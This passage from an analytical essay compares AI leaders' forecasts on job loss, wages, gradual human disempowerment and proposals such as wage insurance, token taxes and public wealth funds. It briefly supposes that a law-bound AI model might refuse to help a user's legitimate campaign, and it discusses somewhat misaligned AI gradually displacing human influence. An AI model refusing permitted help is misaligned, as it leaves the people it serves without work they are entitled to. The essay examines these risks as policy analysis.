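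But Amodei accepts a similar argument when he warns that democracy depends on the economy's need for people. By his own standards, then, he should say how people could keep their leverage or what could replace it, but he proposes mostly taxes and philanthropy. Altman's omission is also a fault, because he offers wide access as the alternative to rule by a few companies without considering how people could lose influence even if everyone had access.

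How much these faults matter depends on whether the thesis is right. On LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers debate, a reader of the post by Kulveit and colleagues wanted more concrete scenarios and clearer empirical claims, and named rentier states as one of the few examples. This criticism is fair. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both their paper and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. The three leaders can't easily make that objection, because they expect rapid progress too.

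*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* examines the three spheres separately and finds the economic argument "unconvincing as stated". A sceptic can point out that people without jobs could own shares in AI companies or live on taxes from them, though whether such income would protect their influence is a separate question. The essay takes more seriously a version of the thesis in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and considers it possibly plausible.

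### Could aligned AI warn people in time?

If everyone had an AI that understood their interests and served them faithfully, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise while they still had jobs and votes. Amodei hopes for something like this when he writes that people may be able to use AI to anticipate and prevent its indirect harms. Kulveit and colleagues include the idea among their remedies, proposing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with automated institutions better than people can.

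They still don't think alignment is enough, and the disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Almost by definition, an AI that acted on the considered wishes of humanity as a whole would not let people lose control against their will, but one that does what its operator wants could help a company dismiss its staff or a ministry ignore its citizens. Companies and governments will operate much of the world's AI, so even a perfectly obedient AI would often serve them rather than the public.

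A citizen's advocate might also be badly outmatched. If a person has one ordinary model and a ministry runs tens of thousands of better ones, the ministry's models could win most arguments, or persuade the advocate that the ministry is right. And an assistant trained to obey the law might refuse to help with a campaign that threatened to bring down the government, even if its user needed that help.

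A warning also doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Suppose a shopkeeper's AI explains that automation is weakening everyone's bargaining power. The shopkeeper will still lose customers to an automated rival, so the AI's honest advice may be to automate too. Advocates would help more if they could negotiate binding agreements on behalf of millions of people, and Kulveit and colleagues call for investment in tools for collective bargaining. But people would need these agreements early, while companies and governments still had a reason to sign them.

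Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, largely agrees with its thesis but writes that all the known solutions "seem horrible".

### Could voters or the law stop it?

People who lose their jobs can still vote, so they could elect governments that limit automation. Amodei believes a public backlash against AI is already growing. He thinks it could be a useful corrective, but complains that much of it concerns the wrong problems, such as data centres' water use.

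Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might take their policies and the wording of laws from AI systems that nobody can properly question. More direct democracy might not help, since AI would also shape the culture in which voters form their opinions. These are good reasons to think that voting could fail, but they don't show that it will. They are weakest for the next few years, while most people still work and pay taxes.

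In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he was asking the industry to slow down, according to Free Press Journal. If his earlier view was right, voters who fully understand the danger could still have to choose between losing influence to AI and losing ground to a rival country, which may be a harder problem than being misled.

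*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) challenges trust in law with a mathematical model of a strong party and a weak one, in which the weak party's fate depends on how much the strong one cares about it. If AI remains a tool, the strong party is whoever controls it, and everyone else depends on those people's goodwill. If the law restrains AI, people depend on whoever enforces the law. Institutions can also protect the weak by making conflict damaging to the strong, but only while the damage stays large compared with what AI can produce. A fine that would ruin a company today might be trivial to one whose output had grown a thousandfold.

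The model also gives some grounds for hope. In the version used for the paper's calculations, people don't need AI to be perfectly aligned if their productivity rises as fast as AI's abilities. This supports OpenAI's idea of letting AI's lead over people grow only as safety methods and human abilities improve. The paper adds that control over chips and data centres preserves leverage over AI, although that leverage belongs to whoever controls them.

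Kulveit and colleagues think human disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct the world's resources toward ends they had chosen. Someone could accept that people will lose influence but deny that this would be a catastrophe, since people might still live well in an economy that AI mostly runs, as many of England's landed aristocrats did after losing power to industrial entrepreneurs. That comparison is too reassuring about comfort, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food, air and farmland that they did. An economy run by AI for AI might put the land to other uses.

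## Whether new work will replace the work AI takes over

Altman expects people to find new work, Amodei thinks they probably won't, and Hassabis leaves open whether they will once AGI arrives. The best-known economic argument for Altman's view doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything.

### Comparative advantage

Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade whenever they differ in what they do relatively well, even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 1,000 contracts or check 200 invoices in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or check one invoice. The AI could draft five contracts in the time it takes to check one invoice, while the person could draft only one. A firm with both therefore gets the most done if the person checks invoices and the AI drafts contracts.

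So the person has work, but the price of AI limits the pay. If the AI costs $10 an hour and checks 200 invoices in that time, each invoice costs 5 cents. An employer who gives one to a person saves those 5 cents, and won't pay more than about 5 cents for the hour the person needs to check it. Explaining the task, sending the file and checking the result also cost money. If they cost 10 cents, the employer loses money even when the person works for nothing.

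Amodei rejects the argument from comparative advantage for these reasons. He writes that its logic starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people.

One reply is that computing power is scarce. If drug companies will pay $10,000 for an hour of the same AI, nobody else can rent it for $10. If checking an invoice by AI then costs $50, a person who can do the same check in an hour is worth up to $50 an hour to the employer. The more valuable the other uses of AI become, the more this scarcity protects people in ordinary jobs.

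Comparative advantage protects workers only while demand for AI grows faster than the supply of chips and the efficiency of the models. Altman says the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, what costs $50 now would cost 5 cents in three years. People can therefore expect to have something to trade, but comparative advantage gives them little reason to expect that it will pay enough to live on.

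### What economic models say about wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat all work as tasks that machines take over from the simplest upward. If automation is slow enough, investment keeps people busy on the remaining tasks, and wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation outpaces investment and too many people compete for the remaining tasks. In the economic policy framework it released in June, Anthropic (2026) cites the paper for scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse.

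In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo, another economist, considers an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He concludes that wages approach the value of the computing needed to do the same work, which is the reasoning behind the 5-cent hour. The share of national income that workers receive as pay approaches zero. Their pay could still rise, because a tiny share of an enormous economy can exceed a large share of today's. A shrinking share alongside rising pay would be the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

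These results depend on how much AI can eventually do, which economic theory can't settle, but past data give some guidance on how often new work appears. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates by Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu of how many new tasks for people appeared in the United States for each task that machines took over. New tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but from 1987 to 2017 only about one appeared for every two that machines took over.

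Altman's claim that "we always find new jobs" therefore fits the four decades after 1947 better than the three after 1987. The slowdown did not bring mass unemployment. But labour's share of US income fell by just over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, so workers can become less important to the economy even while nearly all of them have jobs.

### How fast companies can change

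Amodei treats slow adoption as a delay that start-ups will cut short. By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, even though they consider the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

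A start-up can avoid much of the inertia inside a large company, but it still has to run clinical trials if it develops a drug. Amodei's reply is therefore strongest for work such as marketing or software, where a new firm can simply start selling, and weaker for medicine and other heavily regulated fields. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions that slow useful technology, so they don't count on these delays to protect jobs forever.

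Narayanan also questions whether automating every task would eliminate the job. He points to software, where AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams. Those teams still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. He expects companies to give AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to do the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

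This directly challenges Amodei's argument that AI companies quickly fix whatever their models do badly. A company can't easily collect training examples of work that nobody can describe. The disagreement is over whether AI can learn such work anyway, perhaps by watching people do entire jobs. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. Narayanan accepts that AI could soon overcome its weaknesses in creativity and judgement, and calls the experience of software engineers "no guarantee".

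Recent adoption figures partly support both sides. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25% of US workplaces use AI and another 28.2% expect to within six months. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, which supports Amodei's doubts that adoption will be slow.

But a workplace counts as a user if it uses AI for any part of its business. Korinek and colleagues estimate that tasks for which people already make significant use of AI amount to about 14% of the economy's work, and that AI is involved in roughly a tenth of that, or about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. They call the 14% conservative, but even if AI use were several times higher, most work would still be done without it. Korinek, who now leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how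 AI could impact* (2026) that AI has no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it".

### Moving into physical or personal work

Amodei expects robots to reach physical work before long. He adds that even if AI disrupted only cognitive work, the change would be larger and faster than any before it. In the United States, about 62% of workers are in management, professional, sales and office occupations, so far more people would be looking for other work than left farming in any recent decade.

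People who already do physical work could benefit. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030, wages outside cognitive occupations are 34% higher than they would be without AI, because AI makes the economy richer but can't do this work. The scenarios stop at 2030 because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. The wage gains could end soon after robots become able to do the work.

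Office workers may also struggle to get these jobs. In US survey data from 2010 to 2019, only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job moved out of cognitive work. The share was 28% for sales and office staff and 10% for managers and professionals. Korinek and colleagues suspect the move would be harder still if millions of people tried it at once and other employers had not yet created the jobs they were looking for.

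The AI industry also creates some physical work. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the usual trend in construction. This shows that AI can raise demand for kinds of work that people couldn't easily predict from a list of the tasks it can do. Lichtenberg notes, however, that this work ends when the building is finished.

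Work that depends on a human touch is the clearest exception to the 5-cent limit, because cheap computing can't provide a person to a patient who wants to talk to one. Altman and Hassabis both rely on this preference for people, while Amodei doubts that it could employ nearly everyone. A classification by Korinek and colleagues gives his doubt some support. It puts teachers, social workers and nurses among the cognitive workers whose tasks AI may take over, but not hairdressers and childcare workers. The preference may well save many teaching and nursing jobs, but it would also have to create millions more for people leaving office work, and their customers would need the money to pay them.

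### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated in August 2026. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and compared employment by age.

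Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. (The 16% in an earlier version came from a different calculation, which adjusted for events at individual firms, so the three figures don't form a series.)

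Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, which matches the first steps in Amodei's account of how jobs would be lost. Young people's employment fell where workers mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms. Accounting for education reduced the gap most. Young people's employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups, but by only 9 points once the economists allowed for how many workers in each occupation had been to college. When they also allowed for interest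 rates and remote work, the difference was 8 points, too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

That could mean that something other than AI has hurt graduates. It could also mean that AI hurts graduates more than others because it is good at what universities teach, so that controlling for education hides part of the effect. I would not dismiss AI as a cause, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and it tracks the use of AI to automate work.

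They also found no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment at the firms they followed rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a serious problem for them barely changes the total.

### Unemployment and layoffs

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) looked for the same effects in unemployment figures. They measured exposure by what people use Claude for at work, giving full weight to tasks it does alone and half weight to tasks it helps with. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, according to TechInformed, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 into them. The 14% relative decline in hiring is "barely statistically significant"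 and could partly reflect young people staying in their jobs or changing careers. The exposure measure covers only Claude, though its results broadly agree with surveys of AI use.

McCrory used 18 months of the company's research to reach his July 2026 verdict that AI had had no significant effect. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as expecting AI to cause no noticeable rise in unemployment over the following year.

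Lichtenberg thinks this undercuts Amodei's description of AI as a general substitute for labour. It is evidence against the idea that AI is already replacing workers on a large scale, but Amodei had said in January that this was probably not happening. Unemployment by occupation is also a poor way to detect a hiring freeze, because the statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate whom no law firm hires has never worked in law, so they aren't counted as an unemployed legal worker, and if they take a job in a café they count as employed. McCrory's result and the payroll data can therefore both be right.

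The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when McCrory wrote. Payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. A low unemployment rate means that most people who want work have it, but it gives little information about whether they had to accept worse jobs or how long newcomers have to search.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By Korinek and colleagues' estimates, roughly 1.5 million Americans lose or leave a job and become unemployed in a normal month, so the layoffs Goldman Sachs counted are a tiny part of ordinary turnover.

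The count could be too low, because it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or cut staff to pay for AI that doesn't yet do the work of the people they cut. The figures also vary widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

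Goldman's model, which tries to include jobs that employers never filled, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) reports that the bank's analysts have since seen effects spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Wilkins also warns that there is little evidence of productivity gains, which makes it harder to believe that AI is doing the work those employees would have done.

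The labour market may stay calm only while the economy grows. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have usually waited for downturns to make layoffs from automation. Briggs also estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, or around 15 million people in a labour force of about 170 million. If he is right about the timing of layoffs, we could learn little from several years of calm about what will happen in the next recession.

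### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the US economy at the start of 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. The paper gives their own views, not necessarily Anthropic's. The first three rows of the table are assumptions, and the rest are results.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
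| Share of that work AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10–20% unemployment in Amodei's forecast. For unemployment to rise that high, the share of work done with AI has to grow about twentyfold from its mid-2026 level, displaced office workers have to find it much harder than usual to change occupation, and no new tasks can appear for people. Because Korinek and colleagues assume in advance whether new work will replace the old, their scenarios show how much the outcome depends on that assumption but not whether it is correct.

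In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire increase in GDP. Cognitive workers lose 31% of their total pay, while other workers gain nearly as much. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP could make up the cognitive workers' loss and leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

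How much of the harm comes as lower pay and how much as unemployment depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed, and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than without AI. If wages could fall freely, cognitive unemployment would be 2.6%, but pay would be more than 42% lower. If wages hardly fell, unemployment would reach 24%. Amodei could therefore be right about the damage to office workers even if he is wrong about the unemployment rate.

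Scarce capital lowers average wages in this model. When firms find it hard to add capital, including computing power, average wages in the extreme scenario are 9% lower than without AI. When firms can add as much as they like at the same price, wages are 30% higher. The model can't test the argument that scarce computing protects jobs, because Korinek and colleagues fix in advance how much work AI takes over, however expensive computing is. In reality, expensive computing might lead employers to keep people, though much of the gain might still go to whoever owns the chips.

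Severe job loss could also come without great wealth. In one variation, AI improves productivity only as much as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as thoroughly as in the extreme one, and capital is scarce. GDP is 7% higher than without AI, total pay falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. Amodei and Altman both assume that an economy able to replace its workers will be rich enough to look after them easily, and this case shows how that assumption could be wrong.

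McCrory, who also worked on the scenarios, told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios are "not predetermined". Nearly all the differences between them appear after 2027, so the 2026 figures, which show little change, are consistent with all of them.

### How to test the forecast

At 4% unemployment, about 7 million Americans are out of work. At 10%, about 17 million would be, and at 20%, about 34 million. Annual US unemployment peaked slightly below 10% after the 2008 financial crisis, so even 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, would be higher.

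Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030. For unemployment to reach 10% by then, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by almost 250,000 a month from December 2026, more than twenty times the monthly job loss that Goldman estimated in June. That isn't impossible. Amodei expects the effects to accelerate, and a recession could bring many layoffs at once. But McCrory expects no noticeable rise before mid-2027, and if he is right, the entire increase would have to happen in less than three years.

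The forecast would be right about unemployment if the rate reached 10% by May 2030, mainly because of AI. To distinguish AI's effect from an ordinary recession, economists would check whether unemployment rises fastest in the occupations where companies use AI most, while output keeps growing. If companies use a recession to automate, economists would have to see whether the jobs return when output recovers. This part of the forecast would be wrong if the rate stayed well below 10% through May 2030.

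Amodei's claim about half of entry-level office jobs needs a separate test. The ADP records on young workers in exposed occupations are the best available guide, although that isn't exactly the group he meant. The gap for these workers grew by four percentage points in 11 months, to 19%. At that pace it would reach about 36% in May 2030, which would be terrible for graduates but still less than half.

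Some losses would not appear in either test, because people may stop looking for work, accept fewer hours or take a pay cut. Anthropic recommends tracking labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income alongside unemployment. A fall in labour's share from 60% to 56% by 2030 would match the substantial scenario even if unemployment stayed below 5%.

If unemployment has not reached 10% by 2030, Amodei will have been wrong about the timing, but he could still be right that the job loss will eventually be permanent. The best evidence would be what happens to displaced workers once AI does a large share of cognitive work. Altman's confidence will look justified if they find jobs at similar pay and new tasks appear at least half as fast as AI takes over old ones. If the number of new tasks instead falls toward zero as AI spreads, Amodei will have been right that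 the loss is permanent.

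## Proposals for people who lose their income

Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed both temporary help and permanent income for people who lose their jobs. If Altman is right that new work will appear, these people need money and training until they find it, but if Amodei is right that it probably won't, they need an income that doesn't depend on having a job. The companies give much more detail about temporary help than about permanent income, which would cost far more.

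Hassabis has asked what kind of economy should come after scarcity, but he did not propose a specific tax, fund or payment in his July essay, at Davos or at Stanford. His most detailed suggestion for sharing AI's benefits is that a company give away its discoveries, as Google did with AlphaFold, but this would not replace the income of someone who lost their job.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What starts it | What it leaves open |
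|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance (Anthropic) | Government | People who lose a job and take a worse-paid one | Nothing; useful at 5% unemployment | The cap and the duration |
| Retention tax credits (Anthropic) | Government | Companies that move staff into new roles | Nothing; useful at 5% | The rate |
| Universal capital accounts (Anthropic) | Government, perhaps using AI company shares | Eventually all working-age adults | Nothing; useful at 5% | The deposit, and how to get the shares |
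| Longer unemployment insurance (Anthropic) | Government | Laid-off workers | About 10% unemployment | The duration |
| Basic income (Anthropic, Amodei) | AI companies, investors or consumers | Everyone | Unemployment above historical peaks | The amount and the tax rates |
| Usage tax (Amodei) | AI companies | The public "in some way" | Nothing | How to distribute it |
| Pay after work ends (Amodei) | Employers | Their existing staff | The employer's choice | The amount |
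| Public wealth fund (OpenAI) | Government and AI companies | Every citizen | Nothing | Its size, funding and management |
| Taxes on capital and automated labour (OpenAI) | Investors and companies | Social programmes | Nothing | The rates |
| Automatic safety nets (OpenAI) | Government | Displaced workers | Measures of displacement | Which measures, and what level |
| Shorter working weeks (OpenAI) | Employers | Their staff | Savings from AI | Whether employers must take part |
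| Right to AI (OpenAI) | Not stated | Everyone | Nothing | Which models, and how much use |

### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic groups its June 2026 recommendations by the unemployment rate: about 5%, about 10%, and higher than ever before. For all three levels, it recommends better statistics, a small government unit to track AI's effects, and benefit systems that can handle a sudden rush of claims. During the pandemic, many US states took months to extend unemployment benefits because their computer systems were old.

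At 5% unemployment the economy looks normal, but skills lose their value faster than workers can replace them. Wage insurance temporarily pays people who have to take a lower-paid job part of the difference in wages. The United States has tried it for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Workers aged 50 and over could get half of their lost wages for up to two years, so someone who went from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year before any cap. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites evidence that eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned about as much as others in the long run. Anthropic notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

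Amodei and Jamie Dimon endorsed wage support and retraining in May 2026. Dimon offered the American trade programme as a model but then admitted it was a pretty bad example, according to Fortune (2026). However, research found that the programme's training and other support raised people's earnings for most of a decade, though the effect on annual earnings faded by the end, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If AI changes those skills faster, the benefits of retraining may fade sooner. Wage insurance also pays nothing to people who can't find another job.

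Retention tax credits would reward companies that adopt AI but move their staff into substantially different roles. It would be hard to avoid paying for jobs that were never in danger. If a company with 100 clerks plans to dismiss 20, and the government offers $5,000 for each clerk it keeps, keeping them all would cost the government $500,000, or $25,000 for each job saved. Requiring a new role would reduce this waste, but it would also tempt companies to rename old jobs. Amodei would "readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies" of such policies because he expects AI's productivity gains to offset them. But the credit wouldn't help graduates who haven't found work, and they appear from the payroll data to be the first to suffer.

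Universal capital accounts would give people investments early so they have some savings when they need them. The government already puts money into accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and to workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and later to all working-age adults, who could spend the money on retraining or moving. It would also let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic admits the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. At 7% a year, a $1,000 deposit would be worth about $1,300 after four years and $3,400 after eighteen.

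Anthropic's main proposal for 10% unemployment is to extend unemployment insurance. Laid-off Americans usually get about half their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Extensions in bad times can start late and unevenly, so Anthropic would make them automatic and uniform across the states. One advantage is that workers wouldn't have to prove AI took their jobs. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage job searches, while Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that people search harder as their benefits run out. Both findings can be true, but searching harder achieves little when there are too few jobs.

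People who run out of benefits, or who have looked for a first job and not found one, would get monthly payments for basic needs. Those who agreed to work in fields short of staff, such as elder care, would get more. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers, provided they apply to every company. Like Kulveit and colleagues, it argues that a company that held back alone would be at a disadvantage to its competitors.

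Anthropic is much less definite about what to do once unemployment passes historical peaks. It would keep extending benefits and gradually make payments more equal, since it is hard to justify paying people according to their old salaries for years. It would also spend more on human-facing jobs. It lists basic income, public funds and several new taxes as possibilities, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It warns that some of the earlier measures could do harm at this stage by tying income more closely to employment.

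Tying these measures to the unemployment rate is risky. Anthropic doesn't say which historical peak it means. If it means the US rate of about 25% in 1933, unemployment could reach 20%, the top of Amodei's range, while basic income remained a research topic. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, unemployment rises by only two percentage points over three decades, because more of the people who lose their jobs leave the labour force. The rate would rise from today's 4% to about 6%, and Anthropic's measures for 10% unemployment would never begin.

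Anthropic sets no thresholds for the other measures it wants governments to watch, such as wages and labour's share of income. Dynan and colleagues suggest a trigger that would work better here. Under their proposal, the government could start buying shares for the public once capital's share of national income passed a set level. They also warn that if governments wait for proof, the owners of capital may become strong enough to block some policies.

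### Amodei's usage tax and pay without work

In May 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" to Axios, named after the small units of text that AI models process. The government would receive "perhaps 3%" of the revenue AI companies earn from use of their models and redistribute it. Axios added that this could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as he expects. Raising $1 trillion at 3% would take about $33 trillion of revenue, more than the roughly $30 trillion the whole US economy produces in a year. If the industry took in $3 trillion, which Amodei later estimated it could, the tax would raise $90 billion.

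Anthropic has since become more hesitant about this tax. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) placed the tax among ideas for moderate disruption and said it deserved serious study, without endorsing it. The June 2026 framework mentions levies on AI use only for the worst case. The 2025 article also cites Korinek and his fellow economist Lee Lockwood, who argue that a tax on AI services sold to people might work while people are the main consumers, but that governments may have to tax computing hardware instead if AI systems come to consume much of what the economy produces.

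In January 2026 Amodei asked companies to use AI to do more with the same staff, and to find new roles for people instead of dismissing them. He also wanted progressive taxes and more giving by the rich. Dynan and colleagues quote his warning to billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of such taxes, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

His most unusual idea, which Kahn quotes from the essay, was that wealthy companies might "pay human employees even long after they are no longer providing economic value". He said Anthropic was considering several pathways for its own employees. Such pay could be generous to people who already work at a rich company, but it would exclude everyone else. It is also hard to reconcile with his forecast that start-ups with few employees will displace older firms. A company that pays 1,000 idle people an annual $80,000 each spends $80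 million a year that a new rival doesn't. A tax on both companies would remove this difference, but a law requiring employers to keep paying former staff wouldn't, because the new rival has no former staff.

### OpenAI's fund, taxes and shorter week

The largest proposal in OpenAI's April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide how to fund it, and doesn't say how large it should be or who should run it.

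Gardels reports a more specific idea of Altman's, that companies above a certain value should hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund kept them all, it would own about a tenth of each company after four years and half after a little under thirty. In July 2026 Altman floated a smaller contribution, in which the leading AI companies would each give 5% of their equity to a US fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the talks were preliminary and that the plan would probably need approval from Congress.

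Senator Bernie Sanders wants half of the companies' stock at once. His bill would create a $7 trillion fund and, if the companies paid a 5% dividend, send every American about $1,000 a year. According to *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026), Altman told Sanders that the public should own part of the industry but that he couldn't support 50%. At the same valuation and dividend, Altman's 5% stake would pay each American about $100 a year.

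OpenAI expects AI to shift income from wages to profits and capital gains, which would weaken the payroll taxes that fund Social Security. It suggests higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or lasting profits from AI, and possibly a tax on automated labour. To set the automated labour tax, a government could count the conversations a chatbot handles for a bank that has closed its call centre, but it would find it much harder to decide how much labour an improved accounting program had replaced.

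The paper also proposes unemployment and wage insurance that would expand automatically when up-to-date measures of the labour market showed enough disruption. Help could then start sooner than if Congress had to vote on it, and a direct measure of displacement would avoid some of the problems with the unemployment rate. But OpenAI doesn't choose a measure, and existing counts of job losses from AI are unreliable.

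OpenAI also wants employers to share what they save through AI by improving pensions and healthcare or trying a 32-hour week, which The Next Web (2026) describes as an "efficiency dividend". If staff work 32 hours instead of 40 for the same weekly pay, the employer pays 25% more per hour, which a 25% rise in productivity would offset. But a rival that used the same productivity gain to dismiss a fifth of its workers would have lower costs, and OpenAI doesn't propose making the shorter week compulsory.

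The proposed "right to AI" would treat basic access to AI like literacy and provide free or cheap places to use it. Access could help people apply for jobs or start a business, but it wouldn't give them money for food. It would also create customers for OpenAI.

### What the payments would amount to

The sums below illustrate roughly how much money the AI industry could provide. They are based on Amodei's guess that the industry could be worth $30 trillion and take in $3 trillion a year, and on a US population of 340 million.

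| Illustration | Calculation | Total per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% public stake, paying out 4% a year | $30 trillion × 10% × 4% | $120 billion | About $350 per resident |
| 3% usage tax | $3 trillion × 3% | $90 billion | About $265 per resident |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 265 million adults × $12,000 | About $3.2 trillion | $12,000 per adult |

If the government paid the proceeds of the stake and the tax only to adults, each would get about $66 a month. Raising the tax rate wouldn't fully fund the basic income, which would cost more than the industry's entire revenue. If the public owned all of the companies, a 4% payout would cover less than two-fifths of its cost.

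Even a modest dividend can require a lot of capital. Alaska's Permanent Fund, built from oil revenue, holds $91 billion and will pay each resident $1,200 in 2026 (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). That is about $120,000 of capital for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people. The dividend is small for a fund of that size partly because the fund also helps pay for the state budget. A national fund with as much capital per person would need about $42 trillion, more than Amodei's estimate for the whole AI industry.

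The AI companies also wouldn't keep most of the value they create. In Amodei's example, customers save four times as much as the AI company charges them, and a tax or public stake limited to AI companies would miss those savings. OpenAI's plan to invest in the businesses that use AI is better in this respect because it would capture some of the savings that those businesses kept as profit. Where businesses passed the savings on as lower prices, the public would benefit directly, but people with no income would still struggle to buy anything.

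### Whether growth would pay for it

Amodei argues that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. Dynan and colleagues show that this depends heavily on who receives the growth. In one of their scenarios for the next 30 years, AI makes GDP 16% higher than current projections, and the richest fifth of households receive all the extra income, partly as wages. In their harshest scenario, GDP is 35% higher, about 6% fewer people work, and the same fifth receive all the extra income as owners of capital. Yet the federal debt improves by 49% of GDP in both scenarios.

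The government gains so little from the faster growth because it taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that it would collect about 15% of the new capital income, compared with 25.9% of the richest fifth's income overall. The 15% is a rough figure that combines a 10% rate on ordinary returns from new investment with a 28% rate on existing assets and unusually high profits, minus an allowance for evasion. If the government collected 25.9% of the new income, the debt would improve by 94% of GDP.

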